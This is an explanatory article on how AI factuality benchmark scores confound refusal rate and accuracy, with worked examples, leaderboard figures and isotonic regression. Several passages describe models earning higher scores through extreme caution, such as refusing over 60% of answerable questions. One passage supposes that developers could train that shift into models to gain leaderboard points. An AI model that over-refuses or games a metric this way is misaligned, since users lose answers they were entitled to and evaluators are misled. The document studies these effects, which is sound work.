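# Adjusting AI evaluation scores for accuracy and refusal rate by subtracting a fitted curve

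## Why evaluation scores are adjusted for accuracy and refusal rate

An evaluation score summarizes how an AI language model did on a fixed set of questions. Many scores are named after an ability, such as honesty or knowing when to decline, but a score can rise just because the model got more questions right or declined to answer more of them. Readers can then mistake the higher score for an improvement in the named ability. Adjusting a score for accuracy or refusal rate means estimating how much of the score that quantity accounts for, subtracting that part, and studying the remainder.

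The problem is easiest to see in tests of factual knowledge, which consist of short questions with one right answer each, such as a date, a name or a figure. A grader, often another language model, marks each reply as correct, wrong or refused. Here "refused" means that the model said it didn't know or gave no answer, not that it turned down a dangerous request.

### Two numbers from one run

The correct-answer rate, c, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the refusal rate, r, is the share that it declines to answer. The shares of correct, wrong and refused replies add up to one, so the share of wrong answers is 1 − c − r, and a single run of the test yields only two independent numbers.

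Neither the correct-answer rate nor the refusal rate is much use alone as a measure of whether a model knows its limits. A wrong answer and a refusal have the same effect on the correct-answer rate, so a model can't lower its score by guessing. A model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong can have the same refusal rate as one that refuses at random. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that prompting a model to be more cautious can raise its refusal rate without improving its judgement.

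Evaluators therefore combine the two. Attempted accuracy, or C/A, is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, c/(1 − r). The F-score is the harmonic mean of c and C/A, which simplifies to 2c/(2 − r). A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering only a few easy questions. The weighted score is c − p(1 − r), where p is the penalty for each attempt. With p at 0.2, a right answer adds 0.8 and a wrong one subtracts 0.2, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%.

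Now take one model and put the same 100 questions to it under two prompts. Under a lenient prompt it gets 40 right, gets 40 wrong and refuses 20. Under a cautious prompt it gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50. (The figures are invented.)

| Measure | Formula | Lenient prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | c | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Refusal rate | r | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Attempted accuracy | c/(1 − r) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
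| F-score | 2c/(2 − r) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Weighted score, p = 0.2 | c − 0.2(1 − r) | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Weighted score, p = 0.5 | c − 0.5(1 − r) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Under the cautious prompt, the model's attempted accuracy rises, its F-score falls, and its weighted score can rise or fall depending on p. None of these changes shows that the model is any better or worse at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose its confidence puts the 100 questions in the same order under both prompts, and it answers the top 80 under the lenient prompt but only the top 50 under the cautious one. Of the 30 answers it drops, 10 were right and 20 were wrong. Only the ordering should count as an ability, and the same ordering produces both columns of the table with two different cut-offs.

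The formulas disagree because each has a different threshold for how often the abandoned answers can be right before dropping them lowers the score. Here a third of them were right. Attempted accuracy rises because the model's answers in general were right more often than that (0.50 under the lenient prompt). The weighted score rises only if the abandoned answers were right less often than p, so it rises at p = 0.5 and falls at p = 0.2. The F-score falls because its threshold is half its own starting value, or about 0.22. Each formula therefore gives caution a different weight, and a change in caution alone will change all the scores.

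This happens with real models too. Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using four system prompts to urge different degrees of caution. They compared each model's most cautious run with its least cautious and expressed each change as a fraction of the metric's average. Attempted accuracy rose in all five models, and the F-score fell in all five, by averages of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively. The weighted score, with p at 0.2, fell in four models and rose in the fifth, Google's Gemma-3-12B. By the break-even rule, fewer than one in five of the answers that Gemma dropped in its most cautious run must have been correct.

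Caution can also inflate a model's score on a test built specifically to measure refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about short passages, many of which they had altered so that refusing was the right response. OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on their F1 score for detecting when to refuse (a different quantity from the F-score above). It missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues attributed the high score to extreme caution.

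### A leaderboard from 2026

The same difficulty affects scores that people quote today. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs and updates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The grader marks answers that are accurate but not detailed enough as partial, and these neither gain nor lose points. The headline score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Leaving partial answers aside, this is 200 times the weighted score at p = 0.5.

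It is accompanied by two other figures, accuracy, which is c, and the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, and is meant to measure how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one. Without partial answers, it equals 1 − r/(1 − c), so it too is a function of c and r. In the two-prompt example, it drops from 67% to 29% when only the prompt changes.

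Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would get a headline score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They reply that the case is rare in practice, which seems fair, since the most reticent model still attempted 42% of the questions and the next one 65%. A milder version of the problem is common, though. When the test came out, the leading models had earned their high scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributed Anthropic's first place to a low hallucination rate, and the places of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* credited that mostly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Combined with the 39% that Jackson and colleagues give for the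 previous best, those figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro left only about 7 questions in 100 without a definite answer, yet it led a table that people read as a ranking of reliability.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved *AA-Omniscience* to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, after removing questions that had become too easy and those it had published. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on version 1.1 with a net score (the new name for the headline score) of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, 11%.

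These published figures are enough to work out the rest for two of the models, roughly, if partial answers count as refusals.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Wrong answers | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refusal rate | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Attempted accuracy | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| F-score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable is ahead on accuracy, Carbon on attempted accuracy and net score, and the F-score is a tie that rounding could tip either way. Which of them has the better sense of what it does not know? Carbon looks like the obvious choice, since it bluffed so rarely. But it also declined more than a third of the test, and the table gives no hint of how many of those questions it would have got right. If the number is large, Carbon is a timid model with a lot of knowledge, and its judgement may be no sharper than Fable's. (Pan and colleagues'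 own measure, the Refusal Index, relies on a second run to collect exactly this missing number.)

Readers do mistake the score for the ability. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Carbon's first place as a sign that it was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's hallucination rate on the leaderboard was less than half of Carbon's.

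Reporting accuracy and caution separately helps, and the company does this in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the weight and the non-hallucination rate, one minus the hallucination rate, another 5%. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because moving from the lenient to the cautious prompt in the example would lose a model 1.0 index points on accuracy and gain it 1.9 on non-hallucination, a net gain of 0.9. The top two models on that index, Carbon and Opus 5.5, were one point apart in early November. Developers can't change the prompt's wording, since every model on the leaderboard gets the same prompt, but they could presumably train the same shift into a model.

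### Subtracting what the rate predicts

The adjustment itself fits on one line:

residual = score − f(rate)

Here f(rate) is the score expected of a model with that correct-answer rate or refusal rate, based on other models or runs. The residual is the model's actual score minus f(rate). If models that get 60% of questions right usually score about 70 on a test of candour, then a model with the same accuracy and a score of 74 has a residual of +4, and one with a score of 67 has a residual of −3. A residual of zero means that the model scored about as expected for its rate, not that it lacks the ability.

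Evaluators adjust scores to find out whether a score ranks models by the ability in its name or only by accuracy or caution. Pan and colleagues wanted to know which factuality scores rank models in the same order from one test to another, since a stable order suggests that the score reflects something real about the models. But accuracy and refusal rate already give a stable order, so a score that merely repackages accuracy would pass this check. Pan and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each score that each rate predicts and ranked the models again on the residuals.

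Someone choosing a model for a legal database may care only about how many right and wrong answers it will give. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, that buyer can use the net score without adjustment, whether it came from knowledge or from declining to answer. The adjustment matters when someone makes a claim about a model's ability to recognise the gaps in its knowledge, for instance that a new training method taught it to do so.

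The only condition on f is that it be monotone, meaning that it never falls, or never rises, as the rate grows. Evaluators usually have good reason to expect the relationship to run in a particular direction, but they rarely know its shape. A model that gets more questions right should not, other things being equal, have a lower expected F-score, but the size of the increase is harder to predict. Scores flatten as they approach their maximum, and going from 40% to 45% accuracy need not raise the expected F-score by the same amount as going from 90% to 95%. If an evaluator fits a straight line to a relationship that flattens out, models in the middle will tend to land above the line and those at the two ends below it, and this pattern is easy to mistake for a difference in ability. A curve with no restriction can pass through every model's score and leave no residual to study. A monotone curve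 is more flexible than a straight line but more restricted than an arbitrary curve, and isotonic regression, the usual way to fit one, needs no formula for its shape. Isotonic regression also gives the same result at the fitted points whether the evaluator records the rate as a percentage or on a stretched scale, since only the order of the rates matters.

Monotonicity is still an assumption, and it can be false. In the two-prompt example, the weighted score at p = 0.5 is 0.00 when the model refuses 20 questions and 0.05 when it refuses 50, and it would be 0.00 again if the model refused all 100. Because the score rises and then falls as refusals increase, no monotone function of the refusal rate can fit it exactly, and the error in the fit remains in the residual.

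## Checking what a score contains beyond the two rates

The residual in that last example contains no information about the model's judgement. The weighted score is calculated only from c and r, so the residual from a poor fit also depends only on c and r. Before fitting any curve, an evaluator should therefore check whether the score uses anything besides the two rates, because otherwise the residual can't contain any information beyond them.

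If a score is a function S(c, r) of accuracy c and refusal rate r, and the fitted curves are f(c) and g(r), then the residual S(c, r) − f(c) − g(r) is also a function of only c and r. Two models with the same rates, measured against the same curves, therefore get the same residual, even if one refuses mostly questions it would have got wrong and the other refuses at random.

Reading the formula is usually enough to check what a score contains. If the formula is missing or unclear, a reader can try to recompute the published scores from the published rates. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Pan and colleagues list a correct-answer rate of 0.34, a refusal rate of 0.06 and a weighted score of −0.60. The formula gives −0.60 when p is 1, but 0.15 when p is 0.2, the value stated in their text. The stated p is wrong, but the score clearly depends only on the two rates.

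A score can pass the check without being informative about judgement. The net score on AA-Omniscience technically passes, because with partial answers, c and r no longer determine the number of wrong answers. But the only information it adds to c and r is the number of answers that were too vague.

Removing only one of the two rates does not solve the problem. If two models have the same correct-answer rate, their weighted scores differ only by p times the difference in their refusal rates. If an evaluator removes accuracy from the weighted score and finds consistent differences between models, those differences reflect only how often the models refuse.

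### Sums, products and the choice of scale

When the evaluator removes both rates at once, the result depends on the form of the formula. The weighted score rearranges into a sum:

c − p(1 − r) = (c − p) + pr

The weighted score is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on c and one that depends only on r, and each part rises with its rate. Additive isotonic regression fits a sum of one monotone function per rate, so it can reproduce the weighted score and leave a residual of zero in every run. In the two-prompt example with p at 0.2, the fall of 0.10 in c lowers the score by 0.10 and the rise of 0.30 in r adds 0.06. Together they account for the full change of −0.04, from 0.24 to 0.20. Ranking models by their residuals would therefore rank them only by rounding error or by error left by stopping the fitting algorithm early.

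The evaluator has to choose whether each curve rises or falls, and the raw data can suggest the wrong direction. In the example, the curve for r should rise, because at a fixed c, more refusals mean fewer wrong answers and a higher score. The weighted score falls as refusals rise in the raw data only because c falls too. If the evaluator imposes a falling curve for r, the fit across many runs is no longer exact, and the residual includes error caused by the wrong direction.

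Attempted accuracy, C/A, is c times 1/(1 − r), and the F-score is c times 2/(2 − r). Neither product equals a function of c plus a function of r for all values of c and r. But the logarithm of each product is a sum, so the residual disappears if the evaluator takes the log of the score before fitting the curve.

The same pair of runs illustrates the difference and appears in the first two rows below. We add two imaginary runs with the refusal rates swapped, then fit the best additive curve to all four.

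| c | r | C/A | Additive fit | Residual | Residual after taking logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.519 | −0.019 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.619 | −0.019 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.781 | +0.019 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.356 | +0.019 | 0 |

Raising r from 0.20 to 0.50 adds 0.300 to C/A when c is 0.40 but only 0.225 when c is 0.30, and an additive fit must use the same increase for both. The same change in r multiplies C/A by 1.6 in both cases, so it adds the same amount on the log scale. An additive fit to the F-score likewise leaves residuals of about 0.006 on the raw scale and zero on the log scale.

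The 0.019 is not a finding about these runs, because it disappears when we take the log of the score. As the previous section noted, isotonic regression doesn't depend on the scale of the rate, but it does depend on the scale of the score. Taking logs doesn't always work, because the log is undefined when a model gets nothing right or when the weighted score is negative, as it often is. For scores made only of c and r, it is sensible to skip the residual with both rates removed, or to report it only as a measure of how far the formula is from a sum.

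### The Refusal Index

To measure more about a model's judgement, a score needs another observation from each model. The obvious candidate is how accurate the model would have been on the questions it refused, and Pan and colleagues based the Refusal Index (RI) on this number.

RI is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. RI doesn't depend on how often the model refuses overall, so a model that refuses twice as often can have the same RI if the order stays the same.

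One run of a test shows whether the model refused each question and whether its answer was right, but it doesn't show either probability. The method therefore uses two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, the evaluator asks only the refused questions again, with a new prompt instructing the model always to answer. Every question then has two marks, refused or not and wrong or not, so the evaluator can count the questions in a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented counts for 100 questions.

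| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, then forced to answer | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Answered in the first pass | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the first pass, the correct-answer rate c is 0.35 and the refusal rate r is 0.5. The third number, μ, is the share of wrong answers once the model has answered everything, and it is also 0.5.

Getting from the table to a correlation takes an assumption. Suppose that each question has two hidden scores, Z_R for the model's tendency to refuse it and Z_W for its tendency to get it wrong, and that across questions the two follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with correlation ρ. The model refuses a question when Z_R exceeds a threshold τ_R and gets it wrong when Z_W exceeds a threshold τ_W. The totals of the table fix both thresholds:

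τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r)  and  τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With r and μ both at 0.5, both thresholds are 0. Only ρ is still unknown. For any value of ρ, the model predicts the share of questions in the refused-and-wrong cell:

p₁₁(ρ) = P(Z_R > τ_R and Z_W > τ_W)

Subtraction gives the other three cells: r − p₁₁ for refused and right, μ − p₁₁ for answered and wrong, and 1 − r − μ + p₁₁ for answered and right. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ρ that makes the observed counts most probable. It maximizes the sum, over the four cells, of each count times the logarithm of the cell's predicted share. Since one cell determines the others, the maximum normally lies where the predicted p₁₁ equals the observed share, here 0.35.

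This ρ is called the tetrachoric correlation. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* traces it to Pearson and describes it as the special case of a model for ordered categories in which both variables are yes-or-no. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) explains that when the two totals are fixed, only one value of ρ matches each p₁₁.

Software normally does the search, but when both thresholds are 0 there is a formula:

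p₁₁ = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Setting p₁₁ to 0.35 gives arcsin(ρ) = 0.2π and so ρ = 0.588. The last step converts this into a rank correlation, using a standard result for the normal distribution:

RI = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.57

Suppose a second model also answers 35 questions correctly and 15 wrongly and refuses 50, but gets 25 of the refused questions right when forced to answer them. Its correct-answer rate, refusal rate, C/A, F-score and weighted score are the same as the first model's, but its RI is 0.31 because it refused more questions that it would have answered correctly.

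The two-prompt example works in the other direction. Under the cautious prompt, the model refused 30 questions that it had answered under the lenient one, 10 of them correctly. If it would also get 3 right out of the 20 questions it refused under both prompts, its RI is 0.51 under the lenient prompt and 0.50 under the cautious one, while its C/A rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

The same thing happens in real results. On SimpleQA, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode answered 4% of questions correctly, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air answered 5% correctly. Both refused 71%. Their F-scores were 0.06 and 0.08. Pan and colleagues put their RIs at 0.34 and 0.15, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap, so something other than c and r must account for that gap.

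Pan and colleagues published a short program that computes RI. Their accompanying text describes the first input as accuracy on attempted questions, but the code divides it by 1 − r, so it has to be c, the share of all questions answered correctly. For the table above, entering 0.35 gives the right RI, while entering the attempted accuracy of 0.70 gives almost 1. The program also returns 0 for a model that refuses no questions or all of them, but RI is undefined in those cases, so the 0 doesn't indicate poor judgement.

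### Evidence for the index

Pan and colleagues tested RI on 16 models and five datasets. SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, test recall. The other three come from FaithEval, which gives the model a passage that contradicts known facts, contradicts itself or lacks the answer.

The most direct test of RI's main claimed advantage is whether it stays stable when only a model's caution changes. The researchers used the SimpleQA runs of five models under four prompts and calculated each metric's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean.

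| Metric | Average coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |
| Attempted accuracy | 0.19 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Correct-answer rate | 0.31 |
| Refusal rate | 0.39 |
| Weighted score | 0.47 |

RI varied about half as much as C/A. Pan and colleagues describe RI as roughly 70% less variable than the other metrics, which is true when C/A, the F-score and the weighted score are averaged. Much of that difference comes from the weighted score, whose mean can be close to zero, which inflates any figure divided by it. RI's coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.09 for four of the models. For Gemma-3-12B it was 0.23, which is lower than the F-score's 0.36 but too high to call RI constant.

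RI varies more across tasks. Averaged over five models, it was 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.56 with passages that contradicted known facts, but 0.24 with passages that contradicted themselves. RI therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

A second test compared RI with a slower way of measuring the same thing. Pan and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and used the share of attempts in which the model answered as its probability of answering. They calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher probability of answering than one it gets wrong. Across models, RI had a correlation of 85% with this AUROC, the highest of any metric they tried. This is decent evidence that RI can rank models using at most two answers per question instead of 100. It doesn't show that RI's values are right, because two measures can rank models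 the same way and still give different values for how good they all are.

There is some reason to question Qwen3-32B's RI of only about 0.34 on SimpleQA. On a mixed set of factual questions, the sampling method separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones very well, with an AUROC above 0.91. RI depends only on the order of the probabilities, while overconfidence concerns their level. This weakens Pan and colleagues' argument that the two results are consistent because the sampled probabilities were also overconfident. The question sets differ, which may explain part of the gap.

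The second pass assumes that a forced answer shows whether the model could have answered correctly when it refused. When two prompts both got an answer to the same question, the answers had the same mark more than 90% of the time, so the wording of the prompt did not change accuracy much. This supports the assumption but can't settle whether it holds for questions a model tends to refuse. The grader also marks any refusal in the second pass as wrong, so if a model answered some questions in the first pass and refused all the others both times, all its refusals would fall in the refused-and-wrong cell and its RI would be near 1. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely refuse in the second pass, but an evaluator should report how often it happens.

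They state three limits. The method only works for models that follow instructions well enough to refuse or answer as told. It may not apply to other kinds of refusal, such as those made for safety reasons. The signal is also weak, and in tests on random subsets of the questions, RI needed about 25% more questions than C/A or the F-score to bring its coefficient of variation down to 0.1.

### The normal assumption

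Tetrachoric correlation assumes that the hidden scores behind yes-or-no data jointly follow a bell curve, but its accuracy depends on only part of that assumption. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data* (2014) points out that the individual scores can be skewed or have several peaks without affecting the result, because a shift in the thresholds makes up for it. The result does depend on the assumed copula, the part of the model that describes how the two scores move together, regardless of their individual shapes.

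Pan and colleagues defended their choice of the normal (Gaussian) copula by comparing it with three others on SimpleQA, using all 16 models and four prompts. The Gaussian had the best average log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) at −1832, followed by Student-t at −1859, Gumbel at −2087 and Clayton at −2200.

This comparison can't show which copula is right, because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one free number, p₁₁. Each of the four copulas has a parameter that can set p₁₁ anywhere between no association and the strongest positive one, so all four should fit perfectly whenever refusals and errors go together. Gumbel and Clayton could fit worse than the Gaussian when the association is negative, but Student-t can't, because it includes the Gaussian as a limiting case. Student-t's lower average must come from the fitting procedure, perhaps from limits on the parameters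 or a search that ended too soon.

The choice of copula can matter a great deal in principle. If nothing is known about the copula, the worked table above is compatible with any rank correlation from about −0.49 to 0.96, depending on how the questions line up inside each cell. The two ends require contrived arrangements, and 0.57 is a reasonable central guess, but that value depends on assuming a bell curve. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* (Moss and Grønneberg, 2023) treats hidden correlations this way. The problem is milder for comparing models, since with the same totals a higher p₁₁ means a higher RI under all four copulas. It is more serious when two models have very different refusal rates, because the comparison then depends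 on the copula.

### Noisy refusals

The estimate also assumes a fixed threshold for refusal, so that a model either always refuses a question or never does. Pan and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary between runs. If a model has a 30% chance of refusing each question in one half of a test and a 30% chance of getting it wrong when forced to answer, and both chances are 70% in the other half, then ranking the questions by either chance gives the same order, and RI is 1 by definition. In an actual run, however, only 29% of questions are both refused and answered wrongly when forced, which the formula turns into an RI of 0.24. A model that refuses erratically will therefore get a lower RI than a consistent one, even if both are most likely to refuse the same questions.

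Some models seem to refuse more erratically than others. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tested small models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in which "unknown" is the correct answer to half of the questions. Rath ran each model twice without further training, changing only the random seed, and counted how many "unknown" answers became stereotyped ones. The share was under 1% for the two models that chose "unknown" most reliably and 27% for the least reliable. The temperature was 0.3, lower than in the RI experiments, but a bias test with a printed "unknown" option is a different task from recalling facts.

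Rath also provides independent support for looking beyond the two rates. In a simulation on the records of one small model, he moved 5% of the refusals to other questions without changing the overall rate. Comparing the overall rates of "unknown" answers detected a change in only 10% of the trials, about what noise would produce, while correlating refusal rates question by question detected it in 99%.

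Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the RI results as of late 2026. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) mentions RI among existing metrics and argues that most of them are global or work prompt by prompt, so they can't detect when a model refuses a question but answers a paraphrase of it. This applies to RI, which would count such a refusal as good or bad judgement depending on which wording the test used.

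### Independence from accuracy

The four-prompt experiment changes how often a model refuses without changing its knowledge, so it supports the claim that RI is independent of r. It provides much less evidence about whether RI is independent of c. Across the 16 models, Pan and colleagues found that a straight-line fit on the correct-answer rate on SimpleQA accounted for about 24% of the variance in average RI, a relationship they call weak. With only 16 models, this result neither proves nor rules out a link.

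Psychologists have faced the same question for longer when measuring how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Many of their measures resemble RI, including gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of these measures on large existing datasets. The measures depended only weakly on whether people tended towards high or low confidence, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task itself. These included some that were designed to remove the dependence on task performance and that researchers had often assumed were free of it. Similarly, there is good evidence so far that RI depends little on a model's caution, but little evidence on whether it depends on accuracy. Including a third number in the formula does not by itself make the score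 independent of accuracy.

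## Fitting the monotone curve and subtracting it

Isotonic regression fits the monotone curve f by least squares.

Suppose an evaluator sorts n models by their correct-answer rates, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and their scores are y₁ to yₙ. For a rising curve, isotonic regression picks the fitted values f₁ to fₙ that minimize

(y₁ − f₁)² + (y₂ − f₂)² + … + (yₙ − fₙ)²  subject to  f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ

Models with the same rate must get the same fitted value, since f is a function of the rate. *A Geometrical Approach to Iterative Isotone Regression* (2012) describes the solution as a projection, which is the sequence closest to the observed scores among all sequences that never decrease. This closest sequence always exists and is unique.

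The isotonic R² measures how much of the score the curve accounts for:

isotonic R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean score)

It is 1 if the score never falls as the rate grows and models with equal rates have equal scores. It is 0 if the best-fitting non-decreasing curve is a flat line.

### The algorithm by hand

The usual way to find the fitted values is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is simple enough to do on paper:

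1. Sort the models by the rate.
2. Where several models have the same rate, replace their scores with the average and remember how many models it stands for.
3. Go through the list from the lowest rate to the highest. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, merge the two into a block and give the block the average score of all its models.
4. After each merge, compare the new block with the one before it, and merge again if the order is still wrong.
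5. Stop when the values never fall, then subtract each model's fitted value from its score.

This example uses the SimpleQA results that Pan and colleagues list for 16 models, rounded to two decimals. In their own analysis, they fitted a separate curve to each model across several settings, but the algorithm is the same. The score is attempted accuracy, C/A, and the covariate is c, which has 12 different values across the 16 models.

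| c | Models | Average C/A | Fitted C/A | Residuals, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.370 | 0.181 | +0.19 |
| 0.03 | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B | 0.165 | 0.181 | +0.03, −0.06 |
| 0.04 | Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 0.140 | 0.181 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4.5-Air, Gemma-3-12B | 0.143 | 0.181 | +0.02, −0.01, −0.12 |
| 0.06 | GLM-4.5 | 0.310 | 0.225 | +0.09 |
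| 0.08 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.140 | 0.225 | −0.09 |
| 0.09 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.580 | 0.350 | +0.23 |
| 0.13 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.190 | 0.350 | −0.16 |
| 0.16 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.320 | 0.350 | −0.03 |
| 0.19 | Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.330 | 0.350 | −0.01, −0.03 |
| 0.34 | GPT-4.1 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 0.38 | Qwen3-235B | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |

The first value is 0.370, and the second, an average of two models, is 0.165. Because the second is lower, they merge into a block of three models with an average of 0.233. The next value, 0.140, is lower than that average, so it joins the block and reduces the average to 0.210. Adding the three models at c = 0.05 reduces it to 0.181. GLM-4.5, at 0.310, is above that average and starts a new block. Adding Flash Lite lowers the new block's average to 0.225, which is still above 0.181, so the blocks don't need to merge.

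Claude Sonnet 4 starts the next block at 0.580. Adding GPT-4.1 mini lowers the block's average to 0.385, adding DeepSeek-V3 lowers it to 0.363, and adding the two models at c = 0.19 lowers it to 0.350. GPT-4.1 is just above this at 0.360, and Qwen3-235B is well above it at 0.590, so each forms its own block. The finished curve has five steps, and its isotonic R² is 0.57.

Each step of the curve is the average score of the models in that block, so their residuals always add up to zero. A residual therefore mainly shows how a model compares with the others in its block, and one unusual model can change the residuals of the rest. GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest residual of all 16 models, at −0.16, but much of that is because Sonnet 4 raised the block's average. Refitting the curve without Sonnet 4 raises GPT-4.1 mini's residual to −0.02.

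Rounding c also affects the blocks. Pan and colleagues used thousands of questions, so the three models at c = 0.05 probably have slightly different unrounded rates. An evaluator with the original counts should sort by the unrounded rates.

The two Claude models have the largest positive residuals, but these may reflect the models' high refusal rates (85% and 93%) rather than good judgement, because removing the effect of c from C/A does not remove the effect of r.

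### Results for three scores

The same procedure gives very different results for the F-score and the Refusal Index.

| Score | Direction of curve | Isotonic R² | Steps in the curve | R² of a straight line in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | rising | 0.998 | 11 | 0.98 |
| C/A | rising | 0.57 | 5 | 0.36 |
| RI | rising | 0.03 | 2 | 0 |
| RI | falling | 0.19 | 5 | 0.01 |

In these data, the F-score depends almost entirely on c and rises with it, even though the models' refusal rates range from 6% to 93%. The refusal rate r affects the F-score only through the factor 2/(2 − r), which varies between 1.03 and 1.87 across the 16 models, while c varies between 0.02 and 0.38. No model's residual is larger than 0.01, so a ranking by residuals would depend on differences about as small as the rounding in the published figures.

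Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) state in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that no other monotone function in the same direction can achieve a higher R² than the isotonic fit on the same data. A low isotonic R² is therefore informative, because it is an upper limit for every curve in that direction. In this column of results, no rising curve relating RI to c accounts for more than 3% of the variance, and no falling curve accounts for more than 19%.

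This also shows that the 24% Pan and colleagues report for a straight line can't come from the same column. A straight line is monotone, so it can't do better than 19%, and it reaches only 1%. They plotted each model's average RI, so they must have averaged over other runs too.

Pan and colleagues report an RI of 0.25 for Gemma-3-12B, but their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Replacing 0.25 with the interval's midpoint, 0.06, would change Gemma's residual a lot but would have little effect on the isotonic R². It would go from 0.03 to 0.05 for the rising curve and from 0.19 to 0.17 for the falling one.

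### Choosing the direction first

The evaluator has to decide whether the curve rises or falls before looking at the fit. Pan and colleagues chose the direction based on the relationship they expected between each score and each rate. The choice is easy for C/A and the F-score because both formulas increase with c. It is less clear for RI, which Pan and colleagues designed to be independent of accuracy.

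The evaluator could choose the curve's direction from the sign of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares the number of pairs of models in the same order on both measures with the number in opposite orders. For RI and c, τ is slightly negative, which would select the falling curve and its higher R² of 0.19. But nearly all of that R² comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has the lowest c of the 16 models and shares the highest RI, 0.52, with Sonnet 4. Without Haiku, the falling curve accounts for only 2% of the variance.

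Choosing the curve's direction after seeing the data also generally inflates R². With two models and random scores, a rising curve fits perfectly half the time and a falling curve fits perfectly the other half, so picking the better one always gives a perfect fit. The effect is smaller with more models, but the average R² can still be up to twice what a direction fixed in advance would give. When there is no clear expectation about the direction, as with RI, it is better to report the fits in both directions.

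A curve allowed to both rise and fall would leave no residual, since any sequence of scores is the sum of a rising sequence and a falling one. *A Geometrical Approach to Iterative Isotone Regression* uses this decomposition to estimate non-monotone curves, which is a different task from removing a covariate.

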